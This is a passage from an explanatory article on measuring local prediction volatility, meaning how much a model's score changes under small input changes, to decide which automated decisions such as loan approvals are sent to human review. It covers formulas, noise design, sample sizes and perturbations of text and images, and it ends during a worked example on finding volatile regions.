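# Using local prediction volatility to decide which automated decisions need human review

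## What local prediction volatility is and why it might signal risk

Local prediction volatility is how much a model's output varies when the input for a given case changes slightly. Suppose a bank uses a model to estimate each loan applicant's probability of default, and refuses anyone at 0.20 or above. Two applicants, Ana and Ben, both score 0.14. When an analyst lowers each applicant's recorded income by 1%, from $50,000 to $49,500, Ana's score stays the same but Ben's rises to 0.23. Ana would get her loan at either income, while Ben's loan depends on a $500 difference that might come from using a payslip from another month. Some researchers propose using this difference in sensitivity to choose which automated decisions a person should check.

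A model here is any statistical procedure that turns the recorded facts of a case into a number, called the score. In this example, the score is the estimated probability of default. The cutoff is the score at which the automated decision changes (0.20), and the margin is the distance between a case's score and the cutoff, which is 0.06 for both Ana and Ben. The analyst's small, deliberate change to income is a perturbation. Its size is the radius, which determines what counts as "near" a case. These terms vary in the literature. *Assessing robustness of machine learning models using covariate perturbations* (Prakash R, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024), from the model risk group at the bank Wells Fargo, calls the radius a "budget" and measures "perturbed prediction volatility".

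Bank supervisors have worried about such behaviour for years. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on model risk in 2011, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. The FDIC text said that unexpectedly large output changes after small input changes "can indicate an unstable model", and it advised managers who found instability to consider relying less on the model or limiting its use. The three agencies rescinded that guidance in April 2026, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), and the replacement describes testing in general terms and omits the warning about small changes. The old guidance was about whole models, so applying it to Ben alone needs a separate argument.

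### Why each case needs its own signal

Loss is the cost of a wrong decision. Suppose the bank loses $5,000 when it approves somebody who defaults, and forgoes $1,250 when it refuses somebody who would have repaid. If an applicant's true probability of default is *p*, approving costs $5,000*p* on average and refusing costs $1,250(1 − *p*). These costs are equal at *p* = 0.20, so that is the cutoff.

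Prediction risk is the expected loss from acting on a prediction for a given input. It equals E[*L*(*g*(*x*), *Y*) | *X* = *x*], where *g* is the model together with its decision rule, *L* is the loss and *Y* is the true outcome. If Ben's true probability is 0.14, the expected loss is $700 for approving him and $1,075 for refusing him, so the bank should approve. If it is 0.23, the expected loss is $1,150 for approving him and about $960 for refusing him, so approval is a mistake. A bank that knew its scores were true probabilities could calculate prediction risk directly from them and would not need volatility, which matters only because the scores may be wrong.

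A model's track record doesn't show how risky any single prediction is, because accuracy and similar measures are averages over many cases. Barreto, de Castro and colleagues (2026), in *Locus*, call such summaries "global by construction". If the bank's model decides 94% of cases correctly, it gets 600 out of 10,000 applications wrong, but the bank can't tell from the accuracy figure which ones. It also can't check the outcomes when it makes its decisions, because defaults happen months or years later and rejected applicants never get the chance to repay.

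The bank can still flag some applications, which means sending them to a person instead of deciding them automatically. Coverage is the share it still decides automatically. With staff for 1,000 reviews, coverage is 90%. Picking the 1,000 at random would catch about 60 of the 600 errors, so a useful signal has to catch more than that. A flagging rule can make two kinds of mistake. In *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) call a wrong prediction that goes unflagged an "audit risk" and a correct one that takes up a reviewer's time an "audit cost". They argue that because true labels are typically missing in practice, a proxy derived from the model has to guide the choice of what to flag.

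Research on classifiers that may decline to answer goes back to the 1950s. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes such systems as a predictor combined with a "rejector". A perfect rejector would measure the gap between the model and the true relation of inputs to outcomes. Because that relation is unknown, every practical rejector relies on a proxy. Local prediction volatility is one possible proxy, calculated from the model's own predictions for inputs close to the case being decided.

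### The argument from volatility to risk

The reasoning that leads from Ben's jumpy score to a reviewer's desk has three premises.

1. Applicants who differ only slightly usually have similar chances of default.
2. So if the score changes abruptly between two such applicants, the change probably comes from a poor fit and not from the applicants.
3. Decisions that rest on a poorly fitted score go wrong more often, or at greater cost, than other decisions.

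If all three hold, volatile cases carry more prediction risk than steady ones, and a bank with limited staff should review them first.

The second premise is appealing largely because of overfitting. A flexible model can fit the noise in its training data, and Prakash R and colleagues note that complex models tend to learn bumps that do not carry over to new data. Perhaps two people with incomes just under $50,000 happened to default in the training set, and the model learned a rise in predicted risk that begins near Ben's income.

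A little arithmetic shows how far the first two premises reach. Write *f* for the score and *p* for the true probability, *x* for Ben's file and *v* for the perturbed copy. Then

|*f*(*x*) − *p*(*x*)| + |*f*(*v*) − *p*(*v*)| ≥ |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*v*)| − |*p*(*x*) − *p*(*v*)|.

The left side is the sum of the errors in the two scores. Ben's score moved by 0.09. If a 1% cut in income changes the real chance of default by at most 0.01, the two errors add up to at least 0.08, so at least one of the scores is off by 0.04 or more. The inequality doesn't show which one. Ben's score of 0.14 may be exactly right, and the bad score may belong to the copy, who never applied for a loan. The inequality also gives no useful bound on the error when volatility is low. Ana's score did not move, so the right side is zero or less, and her score could still be off by 0.30.

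*Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Dense Regression* (2019) uses sensitivity to perturbation as a surrogate for uncertainty and has a related limitation. Its result linking the variance of the perturbed outputs to the model's sensitivity applies to deviations at least as large as the prediction error. That error is unknown when the model is in use, so in practice the method uses the variance alone.

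Each premise can fail. If a public guarantee scheme covers only borrowers who earn $50,000 or more, and borrowers outside it really do default more often, then the first premise is false at that income and the model's prediction should jump there. Prakash R and colleagues concede that it is generally difficult to tell this kind of legitimate sensitivity from instability. People seem to draw the distinction informally. *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (2021) reports a user study in which all participants gave a prediction less weight when the example signals overlaid on a case varied a lot, but could accept variation that suited the task. The radius also matters. If Ben's income is halved, a good model's prediction ought to change, and a model whose predictions stay flat under large changes to important inputs may have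 learned too little.

The second premise can also fail if the perturbed copies are unrealistic. If the analyst lowers an applicant's income but leaves the recorded debt-to-income ratio unchanged, the copy describes an applicant who cannot exist. A jump in the prediction for that copy may reveal that the model fits poorly, but only for inputs that no real case will have.

The third premise fails when the score is wrong but the decision is still right. For example, an applicant whose score swings between 0.55 and 0.70 has a volatile prediction but is refused either way. Even a sound argument that volatility signals higher risk would justify review only if the reviewer decides such cases better than the model does. Banerjee and colleagues assume this when they set up the problem.

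### Four things that volatility is not

Outcome noise occurs when people with identical files have different outcomes. Suppose two such applicants have a predicted default risk of 0.15, and everyone like them scores about the same. One loses her job and defaults, while the other repays. The model's estimate may be exactly right and its output steady, yet 15% of these approvals will end in loss. Hendrickx and colleagues observe that more training data does not remove such errors, because the recorded features do not determine the outcome. The problem can be understood as a missing feature, so a reviewer who telephones the employer might help, but a volatility check would not have flagged the file for review.

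*Disagreement among retrained models.* Measuring volatility means changing the input while the model stays fixed, but an analyst can also change the model while the input stays fixed. Suppose the bank trains its model five times, changing only the random seed, the number that sets the chance elements of training. The five versions are about equally accurate, but they give one applicant scores of 0.11, 0.14, 0.18, 0.24 and 0.27. Each version's predictions could barely change around her file, so volatility would be low in all five, yet her loan would depend on which version the bank installed. This kind of disagreement between similarly accurate models is called predictive multiplicity. Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022) define it for risk scores in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, with consumer default among their examples. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction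 Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) describes the same problem in medicine, where a patient's risk estimate and recommended treatment can change with the seed. Volatility and multiplicity may well occur together. Banerjee and colleagues treat variation around a case as a local proxy for multiplicity, though they compute it over several models at once. However, five versions could all have the same ridge at $50,000, in which case they would agree about Ben and all be volatile.

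Local prediction volatility can be zero even when an input is unlike anything in the training data. Suppose an applicant reports an income of $900,000, but the model was trained only on incomes up to $200,000. Many credit models consist of decision trees, which split applicants at particular values of each feature and treat all values beyond the last split the same. A 1% change in her income crosses no split, so her score stays the same and the volatility is zero. Flagging such cases requires a separate calculation of distance from the training data.

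The usual rule for declining to predict looks for low confidence, which it measures from the score alone. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) sets out a version in which the system declines whenever the largest class probability falls below a threshold. An applicant with a default score of 0.48 has a largest class probability of only 0.52, so almost any such rule would flag him, even though his score may move by only a thousandth when his income changes. Confidence also differs from closeness to the cutoff, at least when the cutoff is not one half. An applicant at 0.21 has a largest class probability of 0.79 but a margin of only 0.01. Ana and Ben differ in volatility but have the same score, and therefore the same confidence and margin, so no rule based on the score alone could tell them apart. Banerjee and colleagues make the general point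 that a margin does not guarantee robustness, because a small change in the inputs may carry a case across the decision boundary even when its score is well clear of the cutoff.

Any of these conditions can coincide with volatility, and a ridge is likely where data is sparse. *Detecting and Mitigating Test-time Failure Risks via Model-agnostic Uncertainty Learning* (2021) computes separate scores for noise in the data, shifts between training and use, and limitations of the model.

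### What a model-agnostic measure buys and gives up

Volatility is model-agnostic, meaning it can be measured from a model's inputs and outputs without access to its internals. This is a large practical advantage for a bank that buys its credit model. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) acknowledges that banks may not receive a vendor's code, data or methodology. A bank without them can still submit Ben's file a hundred times with slightly different incomes and compare the scores, even though it cannot retrain the model with new seeds or measure an applicant's distance from training data it has never seen. The same test still works if the vendor replaces the model.

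Local prediction volatility works with any predictor and doesn't require known outcomes. *Locus* also works with any predictor, but Barreto and colleagues fit and calibrate their loss estimates on cases with known outcomes. A new lender has no such cases yet, but it can compute volatility on its first day.

Local prediction volatility is calculated without true labels, so it does not measure accuracy. If a bank's model subtracted 0.10 from every score (leaving aside those already near zero), each applicant's volatility would stay the same, because the shift cancels when one score is compared with another. But the bank would now approve people whose real chance of default is almost 0.30. A model that gave everyone the same score would have no volatility at all. According to Prakash R and colleagues, the deviation of perturbed predictions from the original prediction reflects stability, while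 their deviation from the true response combines stability with bias.

Other tests of reliability use outcomes. *Site-specific Deterministic Temperature and Humidity Forecasts with Explainable and Reliable Machine Learning* (2024) applies two principles from Saria and Subbaswamy: a case should lie close to the training data, and the model should be accurate on the training points nearest to it. Checking the second for Ben would mean finding past borrowers like him and counting how many repaid. Under the Federal Reserve guidance, banks are still expected to compare a model's outputs with real outcomes, whether they bought the model or built it.

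## Measuring the volatility of a single prediction

An analyst measuring the volatility of Ben's score has to choose what kind of perturbations to apply to his file, how large to make them, how many perturbed copies to run through the model, and how to combine the resulting scores into one figure. Different choices produce different figures and sometimes change how cases rank by volatility, so a figure means little unless these choices are reported with it.

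For ordinary tables of data, Prakash R and colleagues use the following calculation. Take a case *x* with score *f*(*x*). Draw *K* random perturbations, *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on, add each one to *x*, and query the model for the score of each copy. The root perturbed prediction volatility, or rPPV, is the root mean square of the changes in the score:

rPPV(*x*) = √( (1/*K*) Σ [*f*(*x* + *d*ₖ) − *f*(*x*)]² ).

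The volatility is the square root of the average squared change in the score. It has the same units as the score, and computing it takes *K* + 1 queries per case.

Suppose the ridge in Ben's score is narrow, so that the model gives him 0.23 at any income between $49,000 and $49,800 and 0.14 at every other income, including the $50,000 he actually earns. The analyst adds random noise to the income in each copy of Ben's data, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of $500. About 32% of the copies land on the ridge, where their scores rise by 0.09, and the other scores don't change. Ben's rPPV is therefore √(0.32 × 0.09²), or about 0.051. A third applicant, Carla, also earns $50,000 and scores 0.14, but her score rises smoothly by 0.01 for every $1,000 of income she loses. Her rPPV under the same noise is 0.005, about a tenth of Ben's.

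### Four ways to summarise the changes

The mean absolute change averages the sizes of the changes without squaring them. Banerjee and colleagues use it in their consistency score. When the changes follow a bell curve, it is about 0.8 times the rPPV, so the two measures rank cases identically. The rankings can differ when a score usually stays put and occasionally jumps. Ben's mean absolute change is 0.029, because the scores of two-thirds of his copies don't change at all. An applicant whose score moved by 0.04 in every copy would rank above Ben on mean absolute change and below him on rPPV.

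The maximum change is a worst-case figure, and for Ben it is 0.09. Its weakness is that it tends to grow with *K*, the number of changes measured. If the changes follow a bell curve, the largest of 100 is typically about 2.7 times the rPPV and the largest of 1,000 is about 3.4 times, so two teams that use different values of *K* can't compare their maxima.

The flip rate is the share of perturbed copies that receive a different decision. Ben's is 32%, because 0.23 is above the bank's cutoff of 0.20, and Carla's is practically zero. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) uses the complement, the share of noisy copies that keep their original class. The paper contrasts this measure with the usual robustness test in machine learning, which checks whether any nearby input changes the class. That test gives the same result whether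 1% or 99% of the neighbourhood flips, and a bank choosing whom to review needs to distinguish those cases.

In their credit-risk tests, Prakash R and colleagues found that the choice among root mean square, mean absolute change and maximum mostly did not change the ranking of three models. This is only mildly reassuring here, because each model's figure is an average over thousands of cases and the bank has to rank individual cases.

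### Designing the noise

Incomes vary by thousands of dollars and ages by a few decades, so noise of one fixed size would be trivial for one input and enormous for the other. Prakash R and colleagues scale it. The noise added to input *j* is

*ε*ⱼ × *b* × *s*ⱼ,

where *s*ⱼ is the standard deviation of that input across the data, *b* is the budget, or radius, and *ε*ⱼ is a random draw from a standard bell curve. If the incomes of the bank's applicants have a standard deviation of $25,000, a budget of 2% gives the $500 noise used for Ben. If a perturbed value falls outside the range found in the data, they move it back to the nearest end of the range.

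Prakash R and colleagues also draw the *ε*'s for different inputs together, with the same correlations as the inputs. A customer with a large credit card bill in June usually has a large one in July, so a copy that raises one bill tends to raise the other. When related inputs push the score in the same direction, moving them together adds up their effects, some of which would cancel if the inputs moved independently. On the three credit models they tested, correlated noise produced average volatility 12% to 17% higher than independent noise. They expect the difference to be small at small budgets unless, as in that dataset, some inputs are very closely related.

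Correlated noise can still produce applicants who cannot exist. It preserves straight-line relationships, and only on average, but a debt-to-income ratio is exactly debt divided by income. It is safer to perturb the debt and the income and then recompute the ratio for each copy.

A second design adapts the noise to the local density of the data, because a $500 difference in income separates Ben from many other applicants if incomes cluster around $50,000, but from very few if he earns $400,000. The analyst sorts each input into bands that hold equal numbers of cases, calculates the spread within each band, smooths the results across neighbouring bands, and reduces the noise where the spread is small. Suppose the spread in Ben's band is $3,000 and the spread in the highest band exceeds the overall figure of $25,000. The formula then uses $3,000 for Ben, and a 2% budget gives noise of $60.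 With that much noise, a copy's income has to fall by more than three standard deviations to reach the ridge, and there is about a 96% chance that 100 copies would all score 0.14. Ben's prediction therefore appears as stable as Ana's under this design, although it appeared very volatile under the first.

The better answer depends on why the bank is asking. Density shows how many people resemble Ben, but not how wrong his recorded income is likely to be. If payslips commonly differ by $500 from month to month, noise of $60 is too small, however many people are in his band.

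Whole-number inputs such as the number of open accounts need different treatment. Prakash R and colleagues round each perturbed value to the nearest whole number, because no real customer has 3.4 accounts. But rounding cancels all noise smaller than one half. If the number of accounts has a standard deviation of 2, a 2% budget produces noise of 0.04, and the count will never change. The measured volatility for that input is then zero, however much the model's prediction changes between three accounts and four. Prakash R and colleagues avoid this by inflating the noise for such inputs, so "a 2% budget" no longer describes the same radius for every column.

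For categorical variables, whose levels have no natural distance between them, they define the distance between two levels as the difference between their average outcomes, rescaled so that the two most different levels are 1 apart. In their Taiwanese credit card data, the default rate was 19.7% for customers with graduate degrees, 23.5% for those with university degrees, 25.6% for high school and 7.7% for "others". High school and "others" are furthest apart, so the distance between them is 1. A university degree is 0.12 from high school and 0.21 from a graduate degree. With a budget of 20% and education as the only categorical variable, the education level in a copy of a university graduate's file could therefore change to high school but not to a graduate degree. With several categorical variables the distances add up, and the copies may contain only combinations that occur in the training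 data.

This design counts categories as near only when their default rates are close, which builds in the premise that nearby applicants have similar chances of default, at least on average. However, it needs known outcomes, which a new lender lacks. It can also treat very different groups as neighbours. In the same data, married customers and those whose marital status was "others" had almost identical default rates, so the measure treats them as almost the same.

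### Sampling only changes that can happen

Another approach is to list the possible changes and sample only from those. In *Responsiveness Verification*, Cheon, Stewart and colleagues (2025) have the analyst specify an "interaction model" for each case. It lists which inputs can change and in which direction, which must change together, and what the knock-on effects are. For instance, it might allow the number of dependants only to rise. In their example on predicting rearrest, a copy that sets a defendant's prior arrests to zero must also set his prior felony arrests to zero.

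A program then draws candidate changes, rejects any that break a rule, adds the knock-on effects and queries the model. With many rules, rejection is slow because most random candidates break at least one, so the program first splits the inputs into groups that no rule connects and samples each group separately. Cheon and colleagues define responsiveness as the share of feasible copies that reach a target output. If the target is "the other decision", responsiveness is a flip rate over feasible changes. The method needs only the model's inputs and outputs.

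One of their experiments shows how much the rules can matter. They trained several hundred models to detect bot accounts and wanted one whose predictions bots could not easily escape by altering their profiles. When they screened the models with a simplified version of the rules for what a bot could change, none of the chosen model's predictions appeared open to such gaming. Under the full rules, 57.1% of the same model's predictions were open to it.

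For Ben, the list of feasible changes might include a payslip from a different month, a card balance from a different statement date and a corrected count of dependants, with every ratio recomputed. His date of birth would stay fixed. By default, Cheon and colleagues draw feasible changes with equal probability because they want to cover every way a model might fail. A bank that wants to know how often an ordinary recording error would flip Ben's decision should instead draw errors in proportion to how often they occur. The framework allows this because the knock-on effects can include measurement noise with its own distribution. But the bank has to supply that distribution, and there are few sources for it besides the bank's own records of corrected files.

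### How the radius changes the ranking

Prakash R and colleagues recommend small budgets and use 2% to 5% for numeric inputs, but no calculation gives the right one. The choice matters because a larger radius doesn't raise everybody's volatility in proportion, as Ben's and Carla's results show. The table gives all four summaries for both of them, with noise of $500 and $5,000. The maximum is a typical value for 100 copies.

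| Noise in income | Applicant | rPPV | Mean absolute change | Maximum | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | Ben | 0.051 | 0.029 | 0.09 | 32% |
| $500 | Carla | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0% |
| $5,000 | Ben | 0.023 | 0.006 | 0.09 | 6% |
| $5,000 | Carla | 0.050 | 0.040 | 0.14 | 12% |

Ben is far more volatile than Carla on every measure when the noise is small, but less volatile on every measure when it is large. With large noise, Ben's copies are spread so widely that only about 6% land on the ridge. The rest fall on either side, where the score is 0.14, while Carla's score keeps changing with her income. On rPPV, the order reverses at noise of about $3,000. Averages over whole datasets don't show this. In the Wells Fargo tests, average volatility rose with the budget for every model, whereas Ben's volatility fell by more than half as the radius grew tenfold. The order of the models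 also shifted in those tests, as a neural network's volatility grew faster than that of the other models.

The radius determines what kind of problem the measure can find. A small radius picks up narrow ridges close to a case, while a large one mostly picks up broad slopes, which are more likely to be genuine. The most defensible choice is a radius that matches some real source of variation. For example, if the bank holds two payslips for some past applicants, it can use the typical difference between their recorded incomes. It would also be sensible to repeat the ranking at half and double the chosen radius. If a different set of applicants ranks highest each time, the bank's choice of whom to review depends partly on an arbitrary setting.

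The number of inputs also affects how far a copy moves. When every input receives independent noise of the same relative size, the total distance grows with the square root of the number of inputs. A 2% budget therefore moves a file with 200 inputs about three times as far as a file with 20, so the same percentage gives a different radius for models with different numbers of inputs. This is one reason rPPV has no natural threshold for "too volatile". Prakash R and colleagues treat their average as a way to compare models, not as a grade for a single model, because it has no upper limit.

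### Volatility is roughly noise times slope

For a smooth model there is a simple formula for volatility, and it shows when the measure adds something to the score and when it doesn't. Start with one input. If the perturbation *d* is small, the change in the score is close to the slope multiplied by the perturbation:

*f*(*x* + *d*) − *f*(*x*) ≈ *f*′(*x*) × *d*.

The slope is a fixed number for a given case, so the root mean square of the change is the size of the slope times the root mean square of *d*. If the noise averages zero and has standard deviation *σ*,

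rPPV(*x*) ≈ *σ* × |*f*′(*x*)|.

Carla's slope is 0.01 per $1,000, and multiplying it by $500 gives 0.005, as before. With several independent inputs, each has its own product, and the volatility is the square root of the sum of the squared products.

The formula fails for Ben because the slope of his score is zero at exactly $50,000. This gives a predicted volatility of zero, but the true volatility at $500 noise is 0.051. The formula also fails for decision trees, because their scores change only at splits, so the analyst has to query the model on noisy copies of the input.

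Logistic regression, the standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, is smooth, and it makes a revealing test case. It multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get the log-odds, *z* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the score. The slope of the score with respect to the log-odds is *p*(1 − *p*). Suppose that the noise in the inputs adds up to noise in the log-odds with a standard deviation of 0.2. Then

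rPPV ≈ 0.2 × *p*(1 − *p*).

That is 0.05 for a case at *p* = 0.5, 0.018 at *p* = 0.9 and 0.002 at *p* = 0.99. The weights are the same for every applicant, so if all applicants' inputs receive the same noise, their log-odds do too. Volatility then depends only on the score, and ranking applicants by volatility is the same as ranking them by how close their scores are to 0.5, which the bank could do without any extra queries.

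Volatility may not even be a useful way to rank cases for review. Suppose a stricter lender uses this logistic model and refuses anyone who scores 0.10 or above. One applicant scores 0.12. On the log-odds scale, her score is −1.99 and the cutoff is −2.20, so the gap is 0.205, or 1.02 standard deviations of the noise. About 15% of her copies fall below the cutoff and get approved. Another applicant scores 0.5. His log-odds are 0, which is 11 standard deviations from the cutoff, so practically none of his copies get approved. Yet his volatility is 0.05 and hers is 0.021. A lender that reviewed the most volatile cases first would review his case before hers, and might never reach hers, even though a small error in her data might have caused her refusal.

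Han and colleagues give a general version of this calculation. For a decision with two outcomes and bell-curve noise, it is

flip rate ≈ Φ(−margin / (*σ* × slope)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the function that converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. The formula is exact if the function that the lender compares with the cutoff is a straight line. It gets worse as that function curves more or as the noise grows. The applicant at 0.12 illustrates both points. On the log-odds scale, where logistic regression is a straight line, the formula gives the exact 15%. On the probability scale, her margin of 0.02 divided by her volatility of 0.021 gives 17%.

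The denominator in that formula is the score volatility, so the flip rate depends on volatility only relative to the margin. Score volatility measures how far the score moves, which matters to a bank that sets interest rates from it, while a bank that only approves or refuses loans needs the flip rate, which measures how often the decision changes. When the cutoff is 0.5, both measures rank cases scored by a logistic model in the same order, which may be why people treat them as the same.

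To find out whether a flexible model's volatility contains information beyond the score, an analyst can calculate changes in log-odds instead of probability, which removes the factor *p*(1 − *p*). Under logistic regression, every case in the example would then have the same volatility, 0.2, so any differences between cases under a more complex model must come from differences in its local slopes or jumps. However, log-odds can give a large value to a change that no lender would care about. A move from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as 0.69, more than the 0.61 for Ben's jump from 0.14 to 0.23.

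In complex models, the score is a much poorer guide to stability than it is in the logistic case. Han and colleagues tested whether an image classifier's confidence could estimate the share of noisy copies that keep their class, and found it a poor estimate in practice. That share falls as the noise grows, but the model's confidence in the original image stays the same. The two roughly agreed only when the noise was very small, because both were near one.

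### How many copies to query

Two analysts who draw different random copies of the same file will get slightly different values for the rPPV. If the changes in the score roughly follow a bell curve, the standard error of the rPPV is the rPPV divided by √(2*K*). At *K* = 100, the number that Prakash R and colleagues use, the standard error is about 7% of the rPPV, so an applicant with a measured volatility of 0.054 isn't reliably more volatile than one at 0.050. Halving the standard error takes 400 copies.

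The error is larger when volatility comes from rare jumps, because the estimate then depends heavily on how many copies happen to hit them. As a result, the measure is sometimes least accurate in the cases where it is most useful. With noise of $5,000, for example, only 6% of Ben's copies land on the ridge, and the standard error at *K* = 100 is about 19% of his rPPV.

Cheon and colleagues give exact limits for flip rates that hold whatever the distribution of the changes. If *s* out of *n* copies flip, the 95% upper limit on the true flip rate is the 95th percentile of a Beta distribution with parameters *s* + 1 and *n* − *s*. When no copies flip, this reduces to 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), so zero flips in 100 copies still allows a true flip rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, the chance of seeing no flips in 100 independent copies is 0.97^100, or just under 5%.

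The same reasoning gives the smallest sample that could support a given claim. To show with 95% confidence that a flip rate is below 10%, an analyst needs at least 29 copies with no flips. Showing that it is below 1% requires at least 299. Estimating the rate itself takes more copies. Cheon and colleagues calculate that, whatever the true rate, a 95% interval no wider than 10 percentage points needs 402 copies, and one no wider than 5 points needs 1,574. They checked the method on a German credit dataset small enough that they could find the true answer by enumerating every feasible change. With 30 copies per case, the average error was 4.4%. The test wrongly declared a prediction unresponsive 0.1% of the time and correctly detected 88% of the unresponsive ones.

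These limits hold for one case at a time. If 10,000 applicants all had a true flip rate of 3%, nearly 500 of them would show no flips in 100 copies. Other applicants would appear at the top of the list only because their copies happened to produce more flips than their true rate would suggest. The limits also cover only sampling error, so they assume that the analyst has described the possible changes correctly. If that description is wrong, drawing more copies will not correct it.

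For a bank with 10,000 applications, *K* = 100 means about a million queries. A small model on the bank's own computers can handle that easily, but it could be expensive if a vendor charges for each query. To limit queries, the bank could reasonably run 100 copies for everyone and several hundred more only for applicants near its threshold for flagging. Anyone with access to the model's internals can sometimes avoid sampling. Han and colleagues needed around 10,000 noisy copies of each image before the estimated share stabilized, which took an hour and 41 minutes on an ordinary processor for 50 images. Their slope formula took 8 seconds. A variant that averages over about five noisy copies took 41 seconds and stayed accurate at larger noise levels.

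### Text and images

For text and images, "near" has to mean "has the same meaning", because a sentence can't be increased by 2% the way a number can. The analyst therefore picks perturbations that should not change the correct answer.

For text, the usual perturbation is a paraphrase. *Inv-Entropy* (2025) prompts ChatGPT for a set number of rewordings of each question. Its experiments left out bare mathematical expressions and questions such as "Which of the following statements is true?", which have no meaning of their own to preserve. Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, report that paraphrases with equivalent meaning can substantially change the confidence of a language model's predictions, even under methods with formal guarantees.

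Smaller edits are possible too. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes an IBM Research tool that offers 68 text perturbations, including typos, extra spaces and different quotation marks. Another language model judged that every formatting edit kept the meaning, but only 74% of the word-level edits did, so an analyst who uses typos and dropped words may be measuring real changes in content as well as volatility. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) used a more lenient test, that the edit must not change the correct answer or remove information needed to reach it, and 99.8% of the cases checked kept all the crucial information. This test suits decisions better, because a loan officer's note can lose some of its tone in a rewrite and still support the same decision.

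The type of edit matters for text as the radius does for numbers, and changing it can reorder the results just as thoroughly. Romanou and colleagues measured the largest drop in accuracy that each type caused, averaged over six multiple-choice tests. Padding the question with spaces, quotation marks or blank lines lowered the accuracy of the small open model Llama 3.1 8B by up to 21.6 percentage points, while paraphrasing did not lower it at all. For GPT-5, the drops were 0.8 points for padding and 5.7 for paraphrasing. They also suggest that a paraphrase written by a language model may make a question easier by putting it into more standard wording. If so, testing with these paraphrases would understate how much a customer's own phrasing matters.

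Here too, average accuracy is a poor substitute for looking at individual cases. Tran reports that swapping in easily confused words changed about fifty answers from each model tested but barely changed its overall accuracy, because the newly wrong and newly right answers nearly cancelled out.

Unlike a credit-scoring model, a language model can give different answers when asked the same question twice. Romanou and colleagues ran each version of a question once, and they acknowledge that their figures therefore mix the effect of the wording with this randomness. An analyst can separate the two by submitting the unchanged file several times. The average squared difference between pairs of those runs is the part due to chance. Subtracting it from the average squared change under perturbation leaves the part due to the edits.

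Some edits change nothing about the case. If a language model reads a loan file as text, the order of the fields should not affect its prediction, and neither should the order of rows or columns in a table. *Robustness is Important* (2025) uses such reordering to test models that fit data, including TabPFN, which is pre-trained to make predictions from tables and designed to disregard both kinds of order. TabPFN's predictions still changed slightly. Reordering gives unusually clean evidence of error because the applicant's chance of default stays the same, so the errors in the two scores must add up to at least the size of any jump between them. When an edit changes the applicant's income, part of the jump may reflect a real change in risk.

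For images, the standard perturbations are flips, rotations, crops and colour shifts, which researchers call augmentations. *To Adapt or Not to Adapt?* (2026) counts how many augmented views of an image keep the original prediction (the complement of the flip rate), then refines the count with a measure of how similar the predicted probabilities are. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), which looks for blood vessels in medical images, submits each image in six orientations, returns the outputs to the original orientation, and calculates the variance of the six predictions at each pixel. A 180° rotation changes nearly every pixel, so the rotated image is far from the original in pixel distance, but it still shows the same vessels.

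That variance measures how far the predictions lie from their own average, while rPPV measures how far they lie from the original prediction. The squared rPPV equals the variance plus the square of the gap between that average and the original prediction. If every perturbed copy of a file scored 0.23 and the original scored 0.14, the variance would be zero and the rPPV 0.09, so a measure based on variance alone would miss any shift that all the copies share. *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* (2026) tested the common assumption that a model's average prediction over augmented copies is close to its prediction for the clean image, and found that it fails systematically on three sets of small medical images.

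An analyst can also bring back a numerical radius by adding noise to embeddings, the long lists of numbers that language models convert text into before processing it. *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs* (2024) samples points within a bounded distance of a case's embedding, and Banerjee and colleagues do something similar at a fixed distance. The radius is then as easy to adjust as it was for Ben's income, and no one has to write or check paraphrases. But a point near an embedding may not correspond to any text a person could write, so the analyst may again be testing the model on inputs that will never arise. Adding noise to embeddings also requires access to the model's internals, so a bank that can only submit files to its vendor's model and read the scores cannot use this method.

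## Finding volatile regions and the cause of the volatility

If most applicants who earn a little under $50,000 have high volatility readings like Ben's, the bank has found a volatile region, meaning a group of volatile cases that it can describe by their inputs. A region is more useful than a list of names because it helps the bank look for a cause. Depending on the cause, the bank might retrain its model, ask applicants for a second payslip, or leave the model alone because the jump is real.

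### From single readings to a region

Prakash R and colleagues offer two routes from readings to regions. One is to pick out the most volatile cases, for example the top 5% by rPPV, and compare them with the rest on each input. The comparison uses the population stability index (PSI), which banks normally use to check whether current applicants resemble those on whom they built a model. The analyst divides an input into bands and calculates

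PSI = Σ (*h*ⱼ − *r*ⱼ) × ln(*h*ⱼ / *r*ⱼ),

where *h*ⱼ is the share of the highly volatile cases that fall in band *j* and *r*ⱼ is the share of the rest. The PSI is zero when the shares match in every band, and it grows as they diverge.

Suppose the bank has readings for 10,000 applicants and compares the 500 most volatile with the other 9,500.

| Income | Most volatile 500 | Other 9,500 | Contribution to PSI |
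|---|---|---|---|
| Under $40,000 | 20% | 30% | 0.04 |
| $40,000 to $48,000 | 10% | 20% | 0.07 |
| $48,000 to $51,000 | 50% | 5% | 1.04 |
| Over $51,000 | 20% | 45% | 0.20 |

The PSI for income is 1.35. If the PSI for age is 0.03, the analyst should start with income. Most of the income PSI comes from one band, so the analyst can already describe the region as applicants who earn between $48,000 and $51,000.

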